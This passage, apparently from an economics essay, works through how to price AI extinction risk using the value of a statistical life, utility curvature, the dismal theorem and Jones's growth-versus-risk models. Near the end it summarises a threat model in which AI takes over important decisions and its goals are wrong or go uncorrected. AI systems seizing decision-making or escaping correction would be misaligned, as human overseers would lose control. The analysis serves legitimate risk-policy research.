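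Matheny also made a calculation that assumes humanity would die out within a generation anyway, which leaves out nearly all of those people. Ordinary VSLs would still justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, as RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports. The astronomer Martin Rees estimated only $1 billion a year. In Boslough's (2019) reconstruction, Rees assumed that an impact every few million years would kill a billion people, valued at several million dollars each, and that recovery would cost a decade of world output. Rees's estimate should include the recovery cost because most people would survive. But adding lost output to a price for extinction would count much of the loss twice, since a person's VSL already includes the consumption they would miss.

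Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have made the fullest case that present lives alone justify large spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they consider a package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the US government up to $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so if such a catastrophe occurs, an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9.

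They assume that the package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For comparison, they put the total at about 1.85%, using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. The calculation then runs:

- A reduction of 0.1 points, times 5/9, times 330 million Americans, saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the low end of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
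- If all the benefit arrives at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Around 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, and the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Under less cautious assumptions, the benefit is $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Those assumptions are a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3%, and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more likely than the smaller reduction assumed above.

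The argument is weakest on the size of the risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them (0.1 percentage points). They call this a low bar, but on their cautious assumptions the package would cost more than it is worth if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points. This doubt matters much less for the AI part of the package. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and at their cautious prices that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

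Their sum also counts only Americans. A measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States acting alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Similarly, a government that counts only its own citizens when it prices an added risk will charge a developer for only a small part of the harm, because the developer exposes everyone else to the same danger.

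Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. They think a government that gave full weight to people who might one day exist would have to impose extreme burdens on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They criticise Matheny for including future lives in a cost-effectiveness estimate and then comparing it with the thresholds governments use for ordinary programmes. This criticism of the $2.50 figure seems fair, but it does not apply to Matheny's figure for a single generation.

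### Whether extinction costs more than the sum of the deaths

All the sums that count only living people rely on the sum-of-lives assumption that the cost of everyone dying equals the number of people times the value of one statistical life. Under this assumption, the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) treats the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad, because each person faces a 10% chance of death either way. Jones adds that many people instinctively feel the two should not be treated alike, and that acting on this instinct could mean accepting less risk from AI.

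That instinct is easy to explain, because humanity could recover from losing 10% of its people but not from extinction. If 10% died, about 830 million people would be gone and 7.5 billion would survive. The world's population has grown by roughly 830 million since 2015, so it could return to its earlier size within a generation. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought most of the loss from extinction lay in the later history that would never happen.

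Future people are therefore the largest omission, and there is no settled way to include them. Posner's allowance for them doubled the total. RealClearScience reports that the writer Bryan Walsh valued every present and future life at $50,000 and got $150 quintillion. That would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on preventing an asteroid strike, more than nine times the size of the world economy. Johnson multiplied $129,000 per year of life by six billion people and by the five billion years before the sun makes the earth uninhabitable, which comes to $3.87 septillion, or nearly 4 followed by 24 zeros. These totals differ so much because each depends on a guess about how many people will ever live and on whether failing to bring someone into existence is a loss at all, neither of which can be determined from wage data.

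Extinction would also destroy languages, religions and other things that outlast any one person. A roofer who takes a dangerous job doesn't put these at risk, so the roofer's pay includes no compensation for losing them. Boslough objects that such irreplaceable losses, along with individual lives, have wildly different values to different people and cannot be objectively quantified. This objection goes too far for individual lives, because people's choices reveal a range of values for small risks. It is stronger for culture, because nobody has had to decide how much to pay for a slightly better chance that all of it survives.

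The absence of survivors affects the sum in both directions. An ordinary death is bad partly because it brings grief and hardship to other people, and a parent who demands extra pay for dangerous work is probably thinking of the children who would be left behind. If everyone dies together, no one is left to grieve or go without support. Johnson notes that the common law applied by US courts gives no damages for death itself, so someone who instantly kills a person without family or loved ones will generally owe nothing. On that reasoning the cost of a quick extinction is zero, which seems to be a good argument against using tort law to price the risk.

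On the other hand, a worker's heirs can spend the danger money. The VSL formula can account for this by giving death a value v(w), the good a person's wealth does after they die, instead of zero. The numerator then becomes u(w) − v(w). When heirs survive, v is positive, so the worker loses somewhat less by dying. Extinction leaves no heirs, so v falls to zero and the price rises. Nobody has measured whether this increase outweighs the effect of the missing grief.

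Concern for other people raises a similar problem. Most parents would pay to protect their children as well as themselves, but the British economist Michael Jones-Lee showed that adding these payments to the sum can be a mistake. If I care about your welfare as you see it, I care about your money as well as your safety, and I would not want you to buy more protection than you would choose for yourself. The extra payments belong in the sum only to the extent that people care more about others' safety than about the rest of their welfare. Parents may well care in this way, and so may anyone who wants humanity to continue.

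The sum also ignores age, applying working adults' VSL to everyone. One check is to count years instead of lives. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, which counts only the benefits to people now alive, assumes a population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose an average of 32.5 years, or 247 billion years in total. At $250,000 per life-year, that is $62 quadrillion, compared with $76 quadrillion at $10 million per life. The life-year estimate is too low, since people who have already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. Counting years therefore changes the total little, though it shifts a good deal of the value from the old to the young.

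### What a society could pay

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, object to simple addition on different grounds. They point out that at the usual VSL, the US population is worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times their estimate of about $800 trillion for the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. They conclude that adding up values based on small risks will overstate what society would pay when very large numbers of lives are at stake.

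Their own method puts deaths and lost income on a single scale. Most earlier work on the economics of disasters had looked only at falls in consumption. Martin and Pindyck consider an event that kills a random fraction φ of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. They set the VSL at s times a person's lifetime consumption, with s = 7 as a middling estimate, and then work out what cut in everybody's consumption would do as much harm as the deaths. With γ for the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, the answer is

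equivalent cut = 1 − [1 + sφ(γ − 1)]^(1/(1 − γ)).

For an event like the influenza of 1918–19, which killed around 5% of the population in some countries, γ = 2 gives a loss of 1 − 1/1.35, or 26% of consumption. Simple addition gives 7 × 5%, or 35%. The formula gives less because each further dollar lost hurts more as people become poorer, so a smaller cut matches the harm. The gap widens quickly with the number of deaths. If one person in seven died, simple addition would give a loss of 100%, while the formula would give 50%.

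Like Jones's model, this one gives the same weight to the certain death of 5% of people and to a 5% chance that everyone dies. For a 1% chance of extinction, the formula gives a permanent 6.5% cut in consumption, while simple addition gives 7%. The objection about the $3,000 trillion therefore matters less for small risks than it first appears to. Nobody would have to pay that sum unless extinction were certain, and the two methods give nearly the same result for risks of 1% or less. This comparison is generous to the model, which assumes that somebody inherits the wealth of the dead.

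Martin and Pindyck built the model for pandemics. If a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people, they find that society should be willing to permanently give up about 10% of its consumption to eliminate the threat. In a harsher version of the model, with pandemics twice as frequent and heavier losses from economic collapses, the figure is 18%. Lowering s from 7 to 2 or 3 still gives 4% to 9%, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's entire budget that year was about $8 billion. These amounts are the most that society would pay, and Martin and Pindyck note that greatly reducing the risk appears to cost far less.

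Society would pay 10% to remove pandemics alone and 23% to remove economic collapses alone. The threat of collapses accounts for about 40% of the amount for pandemics, because people who expect to be poorer put a higher value on avoiding further losses. Society would pay less than 31% to remove both, which is below the 33% total, because money spent on one is no longer available for the other. A price for AI risk worked out on its own also depends on which other catastrophes people still face, and a government that priced each catastrophe separately and added the results would overstate what its citizens were willing to pay.

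## Why the price per unit of risk changes when the risk is large

Multiplying a risk by the VSL assumes that people want the same price for each unit of risk, however many units they take on. The VSL can't support that assumption because it is a slope at one point, the rate at which people trade money for a small change in risk. It is measured among workers whose yearly risk of death is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than many of the risks that people attribute to AI. A worker who accepts a small risk at one price per unit may want a higher price per unit to accept a much larger risk.

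When people pay to remove a large risk, the price per unit of risk falls because paying makes them poorer, as in Martin and Pindyck's model. The price per unit rises if people are instead paid to bear the risk, because they get richer and each further dollar does less for them.

Hammitt's *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* considers how the size of the risk affects what people would pay to avoid a pandemic. At a VSL of $10 million, preventing 100,000 deaths is worth $1 trillion. People pay less per unit for a larger reduction in risk, but this lowers the figure by well under 1%, because 100,000 deaths is a risk of only about 1 in 3,300 for the average American.

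### A worked example

The calibration in *The A.I. Dilemma* is enough to show how big the correction gets. Jones does not do the following calculation, but all of its inputs are Jones's. A year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Set current consumption at 1, the utility of death at 0, and the curvature of utility at γ = 2. The utility function that fits is

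u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

At c = 1, utility is 6 and marginal utility is 1, which gives the ratio of six. Suppose a person faces a single risk p of dying immediately, and any payment changes their consumption by the same percentage every year for the rest of their life.

The linear rule multiplies the risk, p, by 6 to get its price as a share of consumption. A 1% risk therefore costs 6% of consumption, or $2,400 a year. Over 40 years that is $96,000, close to the $100,000 that comes from multiplying 1% by $10 million. A 10% risk costs 60% of consumption.

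The most a person would pay to remove the risk is the share x of consumption that makes a safe but poorer life exactly as good as the gamble:

7 − 1/(1 − x) = 6(1 − p), so x = 6p/(1 + 6p).

For a 10% risk this is 37.5%. The least they would take to bear the risk is the raise y that makes the richer gamble as good as staying safe:

(1 − p)[7 − 1/(1 + y)] = 6, so y = 6p/(1 − 7p).

A 1% risk requires a raise of about 6.5%, and a 10% risk requires a raise of 200%. The last column of the table gives the raise under logarithmic utility.

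| Risk | Linear rule | Most they would pay | Least they would accept | Least they would accept, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% | 37% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% | 95% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | no sum | 348% |

Up to a risk of about 1%, the linear rule is within a tenth of the right answer. At 10%, the least a person would accept to take the risk is more than five times the most they would pay to avoid it. In surveys, people ask more to accept even a small loss than they would pay to avoid it, but the gap here comes entirely from the size of the stakes. A 200% raise for everyone would require the whole economy to triple, so it can't come from moving money between people.

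The same curvature affects surveys. Respondents have trouble understanding tiny risks, so *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) proposes asking about larger risk reductions, stated as percentages. These are easier to understand, but they bias estimates of the curve's slope in known ways.

In the extreme case of certain death, the formula implies that a person would give up six-sevenths of their consumption to survive, which is about $34,000 a year or $1.4 million over 40 years. This is far less than their VSL of $9.6 million because they have nothing more to give. The remaining seventh is about $5,700 a year, and under the formula, life at that level is no better than death. Billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living, so the formula is unreliable far below American incomes.

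### When no payment is enough

With γ = 2, the raise needed grows without limit as the risk approaches 1 in 7, and above that no sum is enough. At 14%, just below 1 in 7, consumption would have to be 43 times what it is now, or $1.7 million a year.

The reason is that utility is bounded at 7, however much the person consumes. At current consumption it is already 6, so unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better. If the chance of surviving falls below six-sevenths, the utility of unlimited wealth multiplied by that chance is less than the utility the person already has.

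Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling. The function that fits the same calibration is 6 + ln c, and the required raise solves

ln(1 + y) = 6p/(1 − p).

To accept a 10% risk of death, a person would then need about 95% more consumption, and for a 1 in 7 risk, 172% more. For a 50% risk, consumption would have to rise to 403 times its current level, about $16 million a year. The amounts become absurdly large as death approaches certainty, but they remain finite for any risk below 100%.

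Wage data can't tell us which function is right. Both give the same price for a workplace risk, and even at 1% they differ by only about a fifth of a percentage point of consumption. The difference comes from γ, which economists estimate from other behaviour, such as saving and investment. Writing v for the value of a year of life in years of consumption, the risk above which no payment suffices is

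1/[1 + (γ − 1)v].

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, puts the range of γ in macroeconomics and finance at 1.5 to 4. With v = 6, the limit is 25% at γ = 1.5 and about 5% at γ = 4. The limit also depends on v. Jones's later paper uses consumption of $56,000, which lowers v to about 4.5 and raises the limit at γ = 2 from 14% to 18%.

The figure of 1 in 7 shouldn't be taken literally. Economists like this family of utility functions partly because it is easy to work with, and we can't infer from anyone's savings what consuming 43 times as much would be worth to them. The steep rise in price is better supported. With γ at 1 or more, a person needs a raise well above the linear rule's 60% to accept a 10% risk, so multiplying by the VSL understates how much people would need to be paid to accept a risk that large.

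### When people are already in danger

A person's price for extra risk also depends on the danger they already face. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, describe a "dead-anyway" effect. Someone who is likely to die has less reason to save money, so a patient with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure.

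The VSL formula divides by the chance of surviving, so the VSL rises with background risk, the risk of death a person already faces. A background risk of 10% raises the VSL by 11%, and one of 50% doubles it. Marcus Williams reportedly puts the risk at 70% in a world without regulation or a slowdown, and someone who believed that should have a VSL more than three times the usual one. At the risks of any ordinary job, the effect is too small to show up in wages, so it need not conflict with Lavetti's finding that deckhands were less averse to extra risk when the danger was already high.

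Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the effect with Russian roulette. A rational player who keeps their money only if they live should pay more to remove one of four bullets from a six-chamber gun than to remove the only bullet, though people tend to think the opposite. With the utility function 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, the player would give up 50% of their consumption to remove the only bullet and 67% to remove one of four.

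The opposing "high-payment" effect is the fall in willingness to pay shown in the worked example. A community living near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to eliminate a tenth of an expected death. One person facing that entire 10% risk would be unlikely to pay that much, because they would have to cover the full amount alone. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much of the risk is removed. Pratt and Zeckhauser consider a population of 100 with one expected death. Total willingness to pay to remove a quarter of the risk is highest when everyone shares the risk equally, but for removing only a tenth, it is highest when one person bears all of it. For willingness to accept, concentrating the risk raises the price, because whoever bears it needs a large payment.

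Background risk also lowers the limit on how much added risk money can compensate for. In the worked example, this limit is (1 − b)/7, where b is the background risk. A person who already has a 50% chance of dying would therefore refuse any sum for an extra eight percentage points of risk.

How much of this applies to extinction depends partly on timing. The formula assumes that the money has no use before the danger arrives. If people expect a disaster in ten years, they can spend their money in the meantime, which weakens the dead-anyway effect.

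*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) argues that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation of the dead-anyway effect depends on there being no markets for annuities and life insurance. An annuity lets people give up money they would leave at death in return for more while they live. The extra money comes from buyers who die early. In an extinction, no one survives to collect it, so no market can remove the effect.

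For government spending, Pratt and Zeckhauser recommend removing the dead-anyway effect. A dying patient spends their own money freely because it is nearly worthless to them, but the taxpayers who would fund a public programme still value theirs. Before knowing who would fall ill, people of equal wealth would agree to buy the most risk reduction per dollar, whoever benefited. This argument holds only if the taxpayers are safer than the patient. With extinction, everyone faces the same risk and everyone's money would be equally useless afterwards, so there is no difference to correct for. A society that believed it had a 50% chance of dying out soon would have good reason to spend about twice as much per unit of risk reduction as it would if the risk were small.

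### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the size of the possible loss has been fixed, and only its probability has varied. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that willingness to pay to avoid a catastrophe can be infinite when nobody knows how bad the outcome could get. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The amount of consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future depends on expected marginal utility, which is the average value of an extra unit across possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. With γ = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth.

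If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, then as outcomes get worse, their probability falls faster than marginal utility rises, so expected marginal utility is finite. But in practice people have to estimate the spread from limited observations, and allowing for that uncertainty gives the distribution a fat tail. The probabilities of extreme outcomes then fall too slowly to offset the rise in marginal utility, so expected marginal utility is infinite. No finite amount of data fixes this, because disasters are rare and the data mostly concern ordinary outcomes.

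To get a usable answer, Weitzman put a floor D under consumption, below which people die, and tied it to a number λ that resembles a VSL:

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ − 1)).

This is the same utility function as in the worked example, where λ = 6 and D is one-seventh of current consumption. Weitzman's λ is higher, at about 100 for an ordinary life, because it compares the value of a whole life with a single year's consumption. With γ = 2, the floor is then about 1% of current consumption. But for a climate catastrophe, Weitzman thought λ should represent something more like the value of a statistical civilization, which is presumably much larger. At λ = 1,000, the floor falls to 0.1%. As λ rises without limit, so does willingness to pay, whatever the evidence. The answer therefore depends on λ, which Weitzman thought nobody could hope to know to better than a factor of ten or so.

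William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the theorem's assumptions were too strong. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If utility falls to minus infinity at zero consumption, society should pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it is 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, considers this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive. The result also requires the tail to be very fat or γ to be very high.

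To see how fat the tail is, Nordhaus looked at changes in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per head fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods and by more than half in about 1%. From these and similar data, he estimated how quickly bigger collapses become rarer, and got exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5, where a lower number means a fatter tail. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

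That threshold seems too high by one. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction z of its starting level shrinks in proportion to z³, expected marginal utility is already infinite at γ = 3. For the lowest exponents, it becomes infinite at a γ of about 2.3. Both values are well within Pindyck's range, so the data are less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. The data also come from countries that survived, so they provide little evidence about outcomes that nobody survives.

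Nordhaus's stronger point is that the theorem is about how bad the future might be, but a policy decision depends on what an action would change. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect how much to spend. Similarly, a very high cost of extinction justifies a safety measure only if the measure lowers the probability of extinction. Nordhaus still thought that unlikely disasters, including "robotic enslavement", deserved careful attention.

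Pindyck responds by capping marginal utility. Zero consumption usually means death, so an extra unit of consumption at that point should be worth something like the VSL, or a multiple of it if future generations are lost as well. In Pindyck's simple model, consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of its current level when the planet warms by T degrees. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. With γ = 2 and no cap, expected marginal utility is 13 times its current level under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If marginal utility stops rising at 10°C, where 91% of consumption is gone, the fat-tailed figure also falls to about 13.

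The cap removes the infinity, but the result then depends heavily on where the cap is set. If losing civilization makes marginal utility above 10°C a hundred times higher, Pindyck's formula gives about 500 for the fat tail instead of 13. Weitzman had already warned that any trick for removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on an arbitrary bound. When Nordhaus first criticised the utility function, which Nordhaus's own climate models also use, Weitzman (2009) replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that this only showed how much those models' results depended on the choice of function. Weitzman seems to have the stronger argument, although the literal claim that society should pay without limit no longer holds.

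Weitzman's theorem is less of a problem for a price that counts only people now alive, because the loss from extinction is capped at the utility those people would have had. Uncertainty about the probability doesn't cause the problem either. If the added risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, expected utility treats it as 1%. The problem returns when the price must also cover civilization and its future, because λ then has no observed value.

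### Figures designed for small trade-offs

A more basic objection is that agencies designed their figures for choosing between measures such as road barriers and air filters, so the figures are meaningless when applied to extinction. Governments don't follow them consistently even for ordinary risks. Pratt and Zeckhauser cite a 1992 Office of Management and Budget study in which the cost of federal regulations ranged from $100,000 to $107 million per premature death averted.

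That inconsistency is evidence about governments, whereas most of the evidence for the VSL comes from the choices of the people at risk. The objection is still a good reason not to multiply $10 million by a 10% risk. But the figure is still useful, because any price for a large risk has to start from how much people value staying alive compared with having more money, and their choices about small risks reveal this. The best use of the VSL is to fix one point on the curve, as in the worked example. The rest of the curve has to come from assumptions about γ, which anyone who prices a large risk should state.

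Those assumptions hardly matter for an added risk below 1%, because the linear rule is then off by less than 10%, while the VSL itself could be wrong by a factor of three or four. Many single decisions, such as releasing one model, may well add less than 1% even if the total risk from AI is much larger.

Pricing small risks at the usual rate gives too low a total when there are many of them. Suppose that each of a hundred releases adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. Priced separately, each is worth 0.6% of consumption, for a total of 60%. But the combined risk is 10%, and people would need a 200% increase in consumption to accept it. To reach that total, the price per unit of risk has to rise after each release, because people are by then both richer and less likely to survive.

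## Models that weigh faster growth against extinction

Whether a risk is worth taking also depends on what people get in return. Roofers and loggers, for example, get higher pay for doing dangerous work. Most economists who study advanced AI assume the return would be faster growth in everyone's consumption, and ask how much extinction risk a society should accept for it. Much of this work starts from two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* by Jones. Both use the VSL to measure what people lose by dying, and γ, the curvature of utility, to measure what they gain by getting richer.

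### Running AI at a yearly risk

In the first model, society chooses how many years to run AI. Each year raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ that everyone dies. Jones sets g at 10%, five times the US growth rate of the past 150 years, as a deliberately optimistic assumption about AI. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the higher amount forever.

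One more year of AI raises consumption c by the proportion g, which is worth g × c × u′(c) in utility. It also carries a probability δ of losing u(c), the whole utility of being alive. Running the AI is worthwhile until the two are equal:

u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, the ratio used in the worked example for large risks. This ratio rises as people get richer, so at some point the risk is no longer worth taking.

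Jones tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, and describes both as completely made up. At 1%, g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ:

| γ | Years of use | Gain in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to raise that value from 6 to 10. For comparison, US income per head has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life rises roughly in line with consumption, so consumption needs to grow only 57% for the same increase.

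At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start using the AI, whatever γ is. The break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. With log utility, a small change in δ around that point can change the recommended period of use from decades to zero. Nobody knows δ to within a factor of two, so the first model is a poor guide to whether to start. It is more useful for showing that the decision to start depends only on the growth rate, the risk and the VSL, while γ determines when to stop.

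### Taking the risk once

In the second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction instead of a yearly one. If people survive it, their consumption grows faster from then on than the 2% a year it would grow without AI. Jones solves for the cutoff δ*, the highest one-time risk at which AI is still worth adopting.

The case of γ = 2 shows how this works. The utility function is again 7 − 1/c, with consumption starting at 1. Let r be the rate at which the future loses weight. Jones sets it at 2%, made up of 1% for mortality and 1% for impatience, net of births. The discounted value of a future in which consumption grows at rate g is

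W = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone were already at the ceiling of utility. The second is the amount by which they fall short of it. Without AI, W is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. AI is worth adopting if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Growth five times as fast makes the future only 5% more valuable, because people on American incomes start so close to the ceiling. Even a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite overnight, only takes them the rest of the way. W is then 350 and the cutoff is 7.1%, or 1 in 14. This is half the cutoff in the worked example, where no payment was enough for a risk above 1 in 7. The cutoff is lower here because ordinary growth would give people part of the gain anyway.

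| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 (near log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists would probably agree. But the objection applies to infinite consumption, which nobody expects, and it doesn't show that γ is 2 rather than, say, 1.2.

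The AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, which includes permanent disempowerment, is almost exactly the cutoff for 10% growth and γ = 2, and more than twice the cutoff for γ = 3. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for 2030 is far below both cutoffs. People who disagree about whether to build advanced AI may therefore agree on everything in the model except the probability. This does not apply when AI also makes people live longer.

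### Why longer lives change the answer

The last two rows of the table show the case where AI cuts the mortality rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ = 2, this raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%.

A year of life at current consumption is worth 6 out of a possible 7, so the ceiling on utility limits the gain from extra consumption to at most 1 per year, while a second year of life adds another 6. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units". At a discount rate of 2%, an endless stream of years counts as 1/0.02 = 50 years. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5%, and the stream counts as about 67 years. A planner who cares only about years of life would accept a 25% risk of losing the 50 years for a 75% chance of getting 67. Lower mortality accounts for nearly all of the 29% cutoff. If AI halved mortality and did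 nothing for growth, the cutoff in the same model would still be about 26%.

Any technology would struggle to double life expectancy, but much smaller gains also matter. Cutting mortality by a tenth, which adds 11 years to a life expectancy of 100, raises the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth from 4.9% to 9.7%. The case for accepting a substantial risk therefore depends far more on medicine than on growth, so evidence about how much AI can reduce mortality is more useful here than another GDP forecast.

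Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the cutoff. For the case where AI brings infinite consumption, Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points. If mortality stays the same, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because the stream of future years counts as 2,000 years with AI and only 182 without it, and a planner who counts years will accept a large risk for an elevenfold increase.

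That last result depends on a discount rate so close to zero that half a percentage point of mortality makes an enormous difference. It also assumes a constant birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones offers a simpler case without this permanent increase in growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting would accept a 50% risk. Much of the benefit in these cases goes to people who do not yet exist, so the VSL cannot be used to value it.

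### Where the VSL enters

The VSL affects both models only through the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption. Jones uses a ratio of 6, and newer figures for the VSL and consumption give almost the same result. The Transportation Department's VSL of $14.2 million, spread over 40 years, is $355,000 a year, a little over six times annual consumption of $56,000.

In the first model, with a yearly risk of 1% and γ = 2, halving the VSL would justify ten years of AI instead of 4.5, at a total risk of about 10%. Doubling it would rule out starting at all. The cutoffs in the second model move less abruptly:

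| Case | VSL halved | $10 million | VSL doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 8.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, γ = 3 | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved, γ = 2 | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved, γ = 3 | 28% | 26.5% | 26% |

If AI only makes people richer, the highest extinction risk worth accepting is nearly inversely proportional to the VSL. But the VSL hardly matters if AI also lengthens lives, because people are then risking their lives to live longer, and the value of life largely cancels out.

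Both models set the utility of death to zero. Jones points out that this is an arbitrary choice of scale, and it doesn't distort the value of ordinary deaths because the other constant in the utility function is chosen to fit the VSL. But the models also set the utility of extinction to zero, which assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. If people thought it twice as bad as that, the cutoff for 10% growth and γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.4%.

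Jones's models have a single planner who decides for everyone, and everyone has the same consumption. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption does more for them and they have less to lose. With γ = 2, the second model gives these cutoffs for people who differ only in how much they consume:

| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff with 10% growth |
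|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 0.4 | 27% |
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 10% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 4.9% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 2.4% |

A planner who adopted AI at a risk of 4% would do what the third person wants and overrule the fourth. The calculation also assumes that all of them get the same proportional raise, although the owners of AI companies would presumably get a larger one than a farmer in Burundi. It does not address whether growth distributed unequally can compensate people for the risk.

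The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is doubtful. In this utility function, the income elasticity of the VSL is γ + 1/v, where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. That is about 2.2 at American incomes. Someone who consumes $8,000 a year, a fifth as much as an American, would have a VSL of $128,000, a seventy-fifth of an American's. The cross-country surveys put the elasticity at 1 or below. At an elasticity of 1, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to everybody, and the rich and the poor have the same risk cutoff. Below 1, the rich would accept more risk than the poor.

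The same formula also makes γ hard to choose. An elasticity of 1 would require a γ of about 0.8, but the cautious cutoffs all come from a γ of 2 or more, which is based on how people save and invest. Evidence on how people value safety at different incomes suggests a lower γ, which means accepting more risk. One function with one γ probably can't describe both kinds of behaviour, which is a reason to distrust any single cutoff from this family.

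### A much lower cutoff

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get cutoffs thousands of times lower. They break extinction down into a chain of events. First, AI that does every economically valuable task better than people has to arrive. Then it has to take over the important decisions, which they expect competition to encourage. Finally, its goals have to be either wrong from the start (it might maximise a measure of consumption that omits fresh water, for example) or right at first but not corrected when circumstances change. If each of these four events has a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is ½ × ½ × (½ + ½ × ½), or about 19%.

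In their model, explosive growth requires a takeover because slow human decisions would otherwise limit the economy. The central case assumes annual growth of 30% after a takeover and 1.75% without one, a discount rate of 3%, and γ = 1.5. The planner would then accept a takeover only if the immediate extinction risk were at most 0.28%. (One passage gives this as 0.0028%, but the paper's tables and summary have 0.28%.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept a takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later. With log utility, these limits are 45% and 42 years.

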